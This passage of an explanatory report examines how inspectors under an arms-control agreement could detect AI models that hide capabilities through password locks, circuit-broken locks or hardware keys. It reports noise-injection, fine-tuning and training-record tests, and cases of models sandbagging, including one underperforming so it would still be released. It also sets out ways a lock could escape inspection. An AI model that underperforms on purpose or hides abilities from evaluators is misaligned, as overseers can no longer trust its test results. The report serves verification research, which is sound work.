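A model that scores 20% normally and 50% at its best with noise has a φ of 2.5. Honest models had values between 1.00 and 1.14, while models told to underperform had values from 1.18 to 10.3. The test also worked on two password-locked models, with values of 5.0 for mathematics and 3.1 for hazardous knowledge. A simple classifier using only φ was right about 96% of the time on models it hadn't seen before.

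In another experiment, Mistral Large's prompt included a note saying that its developers wouldn't release it if it did too well at arithmetic. Nobody told it to underperform, but it got only two thirds of 30 problems right. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30.

The method needs no examples of good answers, so it suits an inspector who can't demonstrate the skill. The inspector also doesn't need to read the weights, as long as someone can add noise to them. A state worried about theft might accept this more readily than handing over the weights.

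Later tests on trained locks have been disappointing. After the blind exercise, the researchers added noise to Cedar and Oak. The average φ was 1.09 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where they weren't. Individual results for the two groups overlapped so much that an inspector would have had trouble choosing a threshold.

The ratio is also unreliable when the original score is very low. If an honest model completes six intrusion tasks out of a hundred, one of the 500 noisy versions might complete nine by luck. That gives a φ of 1.5, well within the range for models that were holding back. Running a long hacking task 500 times would also be expensive, and repeating each run often enough to rule out luck would cost even more.

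### No single method opens every lock

Noise did even worse in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, which compared several ways of recovering hidden skills from four locked Mistral models. Two had plain password locks and two had the stronger circuit-broken locks. Each pair had one base model and one with extra training to follow instructions.

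The researchers also proposed a new method, in which they recorded the activity of the model's attention heads and found the ones that became less coordinated with related heads when the model underperformed. They switched those heads off and trained a small set of numbers to control them, without using the password. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly after each treatment.

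| Treatment | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Retraining selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
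| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |

Full fine-tuning brought one of the password-locked models to only 17.8%, while putting five worked examples in its prompt brought it to 51.4%. Le and colleagues, by contrast, recovered nearly all the hidden accuracy of plain password locks by fine-tuning. How well fine-tuning works evidently depends on the lock and the training set-up, so an inspector has reason to try simpler methods even when a more powerful one is available.

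The results also cast some doubt on how strong circuit-broken locks are. Fine-tuning raised the base model to 58.4%, and writing the start of the model's answer for it worked slightly better. But nothing raised the instruction-trained version above 40%.

### Fine-tuning as a stress test

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing AI models by changing their weights or internal signals as well as their prompts, much as engineers test structures under heavier loads than they expect in use.

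Researchers used eight methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and saved several versions from each method. Including one model that other researchers had released, they had 65 models. They attacked each one with five ways of searching for prompts and six ways of changing the model itself.

The original model scored 70% on questions about hazardous biology. The best version from each of the eight removal methods scored between 24% and 32%. Prompts raised these scores to no more than 39%, but modifying the models raised seven of them to between 57% and 71%. The exception used TAR, which held the score to 36% but left the model barely able to write fluently. The fine-tuning attacks needed no more than 128 examples and 16 training steps.

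Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack that most of the researchers knew nothing about. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what unfamiliar prompts might bring out.

This is useful to an inspector because a password is also an unfamiliar prompt. But the models in these experiments had no password, and the prompts came from people and search programs without access to any secret. A locked model can respond much more strongly to its password than to anything an attacker is likely to find. The circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues tested did so, and an estimate based on fine-tuning would therefore have been far too low for those models.

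Independent testing can at least correct exaggerated claims about a lock's strength. According to *TamperBench* (2026), designers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have found that the best ones last only several hundred. *TamperBench* compares models using nine attacks, with a range of settings for each attack on each model.

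An inspector can try many attacks but not all of them, though, and may still miss the one that works. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, but that trying every possible attack would take far too much computing power.

### What training revealed in the blind exercise

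In the second phase of the UK exercise, the blue team could fine-tune the models. It usually trained a model many times on one correct answer from the task and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tasks, and the team's estimate of the chance that Cedar was underperforming went from 25% to 96%.

But training made the blue team less suspicious of Oak, which was locked. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, so it trained it on general reasoning and programming instead. Oak's hacking score didn't improve, and the team lowered its estimate that Oak was locked from 93% to 49%. Under the rules, that counted as clearing the model. When the researchers later trained Oak on one hacking example, its score on those challenges rose by about 35 percentage points.

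Cedar improved across many subjects after training on one, but Oak did not, so an inspector needs to train a model on the skill the agreement restricts, or something very close to it.

### Comparing the response with that of a reference model

Training also improved honest models. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on graduate-level science after training on one example. The small Llama model gained 10 points on general reasoning, whether the example came from that subject or from programming. Most of the models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

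To allow for this, an inspector can give the same training to a similar model that is known to be honest and subtract its improvement:

excess gain = gain of the submitted model − gain of the reference model

Suppose one worked example raises the submitted model's score on intrusion tasks from 6% to 40%, and the reference model's from 6% to 10%. The submitted model gains 34 points and the reference model gains 4. The 30-point difference would be hard to explain as ordinary learning.

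A suitable reference model is hard to find. The blue team's reference model had 8 billion weights, far fewer than most of the models compared with it. A larger model without hidden capabilities may learn more from one example than the reference does, simply because it is more capable. A rival state's best model may also have a new design and private training data, which would leave inspectors with no comparable reference.

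A small excess gain isn't reassuring if the owner has made the model resist training. Teaching both models something harmless, such as an invented language, could expose general resistance, but not the selective kind that Huang and colleagues designed. For a fair comparison with a lock such as DLR-Lock, inspectors would also have to multiply their training budget by the lock's locking factor.

Some false alarms may matter less to an arms control inspector than they did in the exercise, where the blue team had to tell deliberate underperformance from ordinary learning. An agreement that limits a model's skill at breaking into networks has to cover what the owner could easily make the model do. If one example is enough to take the model over the limit, the owner could provide that example whether or not the model had a lock.

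### Comparing the score with the declared training

Training records let inspectors ask whether a model is as good as it should be. Researchers often estimate the computation in a training run as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations. If honest models with similar training complete 25 to 45 intrusion tasks out of a hundred, one that completes six needs an explanation. If they complete anywhere from 5 to 45, six is unremarkable.

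This check should catch models like Cedar, which had 70 billion weights but behaved like a model with 8 billion. But an inspector who looked only at size would also have wrongly suspected Yew of hiding capabilities. Records of the training computation would have removed that suspicion, because Yew's extra layers did nothing and needed no training.

The check works best when a lock makes a model worse at everything, because the score on any one skill depends heavily on the training data. A model may score low on a subject because its developers filtered that subject out, as they did for Deep Ignorance, and not because of a lock. A small deficit would also be hard to spot. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 percentage points, less than the difference one might expect between two models without locks. As developers find better training methods, older models' results will also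 become a poorer guide to what a new model should achieve.

Complete training records would help more directly. An inspector who had the examples used to build a password lock, or an earlier copy of a tiered model, might find the lock without testing the model. But the records' usefulness depends on their accuracy, and checking that is a separate problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that even if inspectors can run an evaluation securely on the right model, the science of evaluation may be too immature to establish many important facts about the model.

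### Finding a lock and measuring what it hides

If inspectors find a lock, they have good reason to withhold approval until the owner removes it or supplies the key. An owner who locked the model only to prevent theft can explain that. But inspectors still won't know from finding the lock how capable the unlocked model is.

The score after fine-tuning doesn't show inspectors exactly how much skill a lock hid. Training on one example improved the locked model Oak by nearly three times as much as its password did, so counting the whole improvement as hidden skill would have exaggerated what the lock concealed. With circuit-broken models, fine-tuning can instead lead inspectors to underestimate the hidden skill. Once inspectors have a working key, they can test the unlocked model directly, but other keys may exist, and the result is still a lower bound on what the model can do.

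Failing to find a lock doesn't prove that a model has none. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for some simple kinds of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a function that no efficient test will find, even if the inspector has all the weights. In practice, inspectors who find no lock in a large language model may not know whether it has none or they tried the wrong methods.

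Inspectors can still make a limited claim about a model that keeps failing. They might report that it completed at most 12 of 100 intrusion tasks after 5,000 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, and list the methods, settings and demonstrations they used. Anyone relying on that figure would have to judge how likely the owner is to have a better way to bring out the model's abilities.

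## Which inspection rules would make a withheld key useless?

Inspectors can't prove that a model has no lock, but an agreement could make a key hard to use. The most useful rules would let inspectors test the model as the owner actually runs it and would treat any undeclared key as a violation, whatever it unlocks. No single rule covers every kind of lock, and most of the rules require the owner to reveal things that an honest state has good reason to protect.

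### What the main proposals leave open

Scher and Thiergart address hidden capabilities most directly. Their list of tools includes "proof of sufficient capability elicitation", which would show that test results are reliable even if the developer or the model deliberately underperforms. They warn that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI. They see secure testing of the right model as a much narrower technical problem.

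Baker and colleagues break verification into four claims: that the state has described its AI work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that its known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres. They propose six "layers" of checks on these claims. Three are technical and use security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

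They don't try to improve the tests, although they count better evaluations among the unsolved problems. They also point out that verification is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheating state will look for that part. A state with a good lock could do all its work on declared chips in declared data centres and still pass a test it should fail.

An earlier survey by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, covers ten methods for finding unauthorised training runs and data centres, from satellite images to inspections of AI developers, but leaves the checking of model evaluations to future work. All three proposals therefore help more with finding out what a state trained, and on which chips, than what the model can do.

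### Testing the model as the owner uses it

If inspectors keep comparing hashes of the tested model and the model in use, the owner can't swap in a stronger model or apply a key that changes the weights, such as the keys for AdaLoc or a tiered model.

The main problem with this rule is that developers change their models often, and each change produces a new hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping secure records of every change, which could show that the model in use differs only slightly from the tested one. But a slight difference can unlock a model, so inspectors would need to retest it even after a small update.

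The hardware may not be ready either. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart reported that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips worked on only one chip at a time, and that Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks.

A password changes neither the weights nor the code, so inspectors can catch it only by looking at what the owner types. The declarations that Baker and colleagues propose would include usage data, meaning the model's inputs and outputs. Inspectors could take a random sample of the owner's real prompts and check whether the model shows the restricted skill. If a fraction q of the prompts contains the password, the chance that a sample of n prompts includes at least one of them is

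P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 2% of the prompts contain the key, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If one prompt in 10,000 contains it, the chance is only 2%. Sampling would therefore work against a state that used its hidden capability every day, but probably not against one that saved it for a crisis.

Real prompts may contain military plans or people's medical questions, so few states would let foreign inspectors read them. Software on a sealed machine could do the checking and report only the result, but both sides would have to trust the software and the machine.

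### Checking the training code and records

An accurate training record would contain evidence of most locks, such as the poor answers used to train a password-locked model. To hide a lock, the state would have to falsify the record as well as the test result. Inspectors could then check the record for falsification, which may be easier than finding the lock in the finished weights.

Inspectors might expose a false record by re-running parts of the training, but a lock can take up very little of the training. Greenblatt and colleagues used about 5,000 problems to lock a model's mathematics. If each problem were 1,000 tokens long, that would be 5 million tokens, one two-millionth of a 10-trillion-token training run. If the lock were in one short stretch of the training, inspectors who re-ran a random 1% would have about a 1% chance of repeating that stretch.

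Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their methods, designed for large-scale work, might verify a rule that covers 90% of a model's training data but not necessarily one that covers all of it.

Inspectors could improve their chances of catching a lock by always repeating the last stages of training. This is practical for short rounds of fine-tuning, but long runs of reinforcement learning take too much compute to repeat in full. If the repeated stages start from a declared copy of the model and end in exactly the submitted weights, the owner can't have added a lock during them. The owner could still have added one in an earlier stage. The check also requires exactly repeatable calculations, which take some care to achieve on AI chips.

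Inspectors also have to recognise the lock in the record. A few thousand bad answers might look like ordinary low-quality data, and the password Greenblatt and colleagues usually used in their experiments was an unremarkable English sentence. Wasil and colleagues also warn that a developer might conceal code, or finish the work in an organisation that hasn't registered as an AI developer.

This rule places a heavy burden on honest owners, because training data and methods are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a rival could use them to improve its own models.

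### Inspecting the software and chips

A comparison of weights and code would miss a lock such as LLA, which keeps its key in the chip. Inspectors could look for it in the chip itself. Baker and colleagues propose scanning a chip's layout and comparing it with the published design, but they say this still needs research. They would also use secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Secure boot would have to show signs of any tampering, and inspectors would have to make random visits to check for them. States might need to replace chips that weren't secure enough.

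It may be easier to run the model somewhere else. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating some of the owner's work on a small group of computers that both sides trust. If the owner's chips supply a key, the same weights will give very different answers on these computers. Different chips normally produce small rounding differences, but a model locked with LLA is unusable without its key, so inspectors could easily tell this failure from rounding differences. A lock that only weakened the model would require more careful comparison.

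This check needs samples of the owner's real work, because a state could turn the key off during an official test. It also doesn't detect passwords, because a prompt that contains the password will produce the same strong answer on any computer. Inspectors would still have to notice that the answer was stronger than the test results.

### Requiring a version that inspectors can train

Inspectors rely on fine-tuning to bring out hidden skills, so an agreement could require every submitted model to have a standard architecture. This would rule out DLR-Lock's long chains of thin layers and SpecDef's extra layers. But password-locked and tiered models have standard architectures, so the rule would not exclude them.

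A standard architecture would also hold back research, because developers would need permission to try a new design, and it would expose designs they want to keep private. Anthropic has agreed to give six employees of METR, the evaluation organisation, access similar to that of its own risk team. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, this access excludes information about model architecture. A state is even less likely to want to share such information with a rival.

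The agreement could instead require an unlocked checkpoint, a copy of the model that the owner saved before adding the lock. Inspectors would then not have to convert a DLR-Lock model back into an ordinary one. With a tiered model, they could also see which parts the key moves.

Inspectors would have to confirm that the checkpoint was genuine by repeating the training that led from it to the submitted model. Designs such as Private Mask Pre-Training would also be a problem, because they build in the lock from the start and never produce an unlocked version.

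A third option is to treat abnormal resistance to fine-tuning as a violation. Suppose comparable models learn a harmless invented language in 100 GPU-hours and the submitted model takes 640. Its locking factor would be 6.4, about the same as that of the smallest DLR-Lock model. An agreement could cap the factor at, say, three.

This would probably be too harsh as an automatic rule. A new design might be hard to train for innocent reasons, and some developers make models resist fine-tuning so that other people can't remove their safety training. The test would also miss a model that resists training only on the restricted subject.

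It would be fairer to treat resistance to training as a reason for further checks. For unclear findings in general, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe steps, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties. In the meantime, inspectors shouldn't count a low score from a model that can't be trained normally as evidence that the model is weak. The owner could then explain the resistance, supply a trainable version or go without approval.

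### Making owners declare their keys

A declaration rule would require the owner to list every key and apply each one while inspectors test the model. An owner with a legitimate reason for the lock would lose little by complying. Confidential Computing, the protected mode mentioned above, is meant to let two parties use their data together without showing it to each other, so the owner could unlock the model without revealing the key.

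Outside testing offers a partial precedent. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a foreign government body, tested the company's models with cyber classifiers turned off to measure their underlying capability. These classifiers are separate safeguards against misuse and do not lock the weights, but like a lock, they would have hidden some of the models' ability. The tests appear in an account of incidents during external evaluations, so unlocked models need secure test sites.

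A declaration can't prove that the list is complete, because a tiered model can have several keys and the owner might declare only one.

The rule is useful mainly because it makes any undeclared lock a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to measure what the lock hides. Without the rule, a state caught with a lock could say that it was only protecting its model from thieves, and inspectors would have to show that the lock hid a forbidden skill. Even with the rule, inspectors would need good evidence that the lock exists, and the blind exercise with five models showed how easily they can accuse an honest owner.

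The agreement would also need to define a key precisely, because adapters, tools and ordinary system prompts improve a model's answers too. A sensible definition might cover anything the owner uses, or has prepared, that raises the model's score on a restricted task by more than an agreed amount. This would include withheld adapters as well as passwords, and inspectors would not have to argue over whether the owner had technically built a lock.

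### Protecting people who report a lock

An insider can reveal a lock that no test would find. They can report that officials use a stronger version of the model without understanding how the lock works. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use.

Rewards can help. Wasil and colleagues describe a US programme that pays people who report financial violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. After three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch was misusing up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money, the firm paid $415 million to settle and the whistleblowers received $83 million. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an EU channel that lets engineers, contractors and other insiders report AI violations and answer follow-up questions without giving their names.

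Both programmes depend on a government that wants to receive reports. If the government itself ordered the lock, it could stop employees from contacting inspectors and punish those who tried. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial solution. If inspectors interview everyone on a project in private, an employee who reports the lock doesn't stand out.

A bigger weakness is that a lock could involve few people. Training a frontier model takes a large staff, but a small team could add a password lock, and perhaps only a few officials would need to know the password. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably reveal small-scale uses of AI, for much the same reason.

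### Honest reasons to lock a model

A state that gives its best model to a rival's inspectors may be unable to undo the disclosure. The inspectors could copy the weights, use the model or train it further, and so could anyone who stole their copy. Sharing a model that is good at breaking into networks would be especially risky, because an agreement meant to limit that skill could end up spreading it.

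Locks reduce these risks, so some states might refuse to sign an agreement that banned them completely, and those that did sign would have to trust their rivals with unprotected copies. Baker and colleagues note that in earlier arms control, verification methods had to avoid leaking sensitive information to be politically acceptable. A ban that covered publicly released models would also remove a possible safeguard against misuse, such as the tiered access that El Feghali and colleagues want to offer trusted users.

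Protecting the weights from theft doesn't require hiding the model's abilities during a test. A state can encrypt the weights in storage and in transit to the test site, then unlock them under agreed conditions. The agreement could therefore allow locks in general but require the owner to turn them off during inspections. A state could not justify refusing this rule by citing the risk of theft.

### Inspection on the owner's premises

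The fairest compromise may be for inspectors to go to the model. Baker and colleagues describe computing clusters that both sides can secure. These clusters let in a lot of information but let out only a little, such as a finding that a model complies. The owner could host one and load the unlocked model onto it. Inspectors would fine-tune the model there, and the original and every altered copy would stay on the cluster when they left.

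The chips in the cluster would have to come from a source that both sides trust, or the owner could store a key on them. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be hard to tell whether the right model has reached a shared data centre, so inspectors would also need to compare hashes.

The more a test protects each side's secrets, the less freedom inspectors may have. Under Confidential Computing, both sides approve the test program in advance, and it might report only a pass or a fail. That suits a fixed exam, but an inspector looking for a lock needs to follow up odd results and try new training methods. Scher and Thiergart think it may be better to have human inspectors do this kind of work in a well-secured data centre. They also suggest that the two sides could jointly build an AI system to do the testing, if both could trust it.

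Inspectors would also need enough time, which the blue team in the UK exercise didn't have. An agreement could guarantee inspectors a minimum amount of computing for each model and increase it in line with the model's locking factor. Otherwise, an owner could defeat the inspection by making fine-tuning slow.

Wasil and colleagues mention three existing treaties that inspections could follow. The New START nuclear treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. The earlier START I treaty also allowed continuous monitoring of certain sites, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice when one party suspects another. Continuous monitoring would work best for locked models, because the owner can otherwise wait until inspectors leave before using the key. It is also the most intrusive, and a state would probably accept it only at a few declared data centres.

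### What exists in late 2026

As of late 2026, no publicly known arrangement lets the United States and China inspect each other's models. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. At the regional summit that month, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

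Cooperation between allies goes further. In October, the Trump administration reportedly stopped asking American developers to withhold unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph). Since 2 August, the European Commission has had legal powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. If the answers are insufficient, it can carry out its own evaluation (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

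The deepest access described publicly is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. That is close to what an inspector would want to find a lock, but OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed the terms with them.
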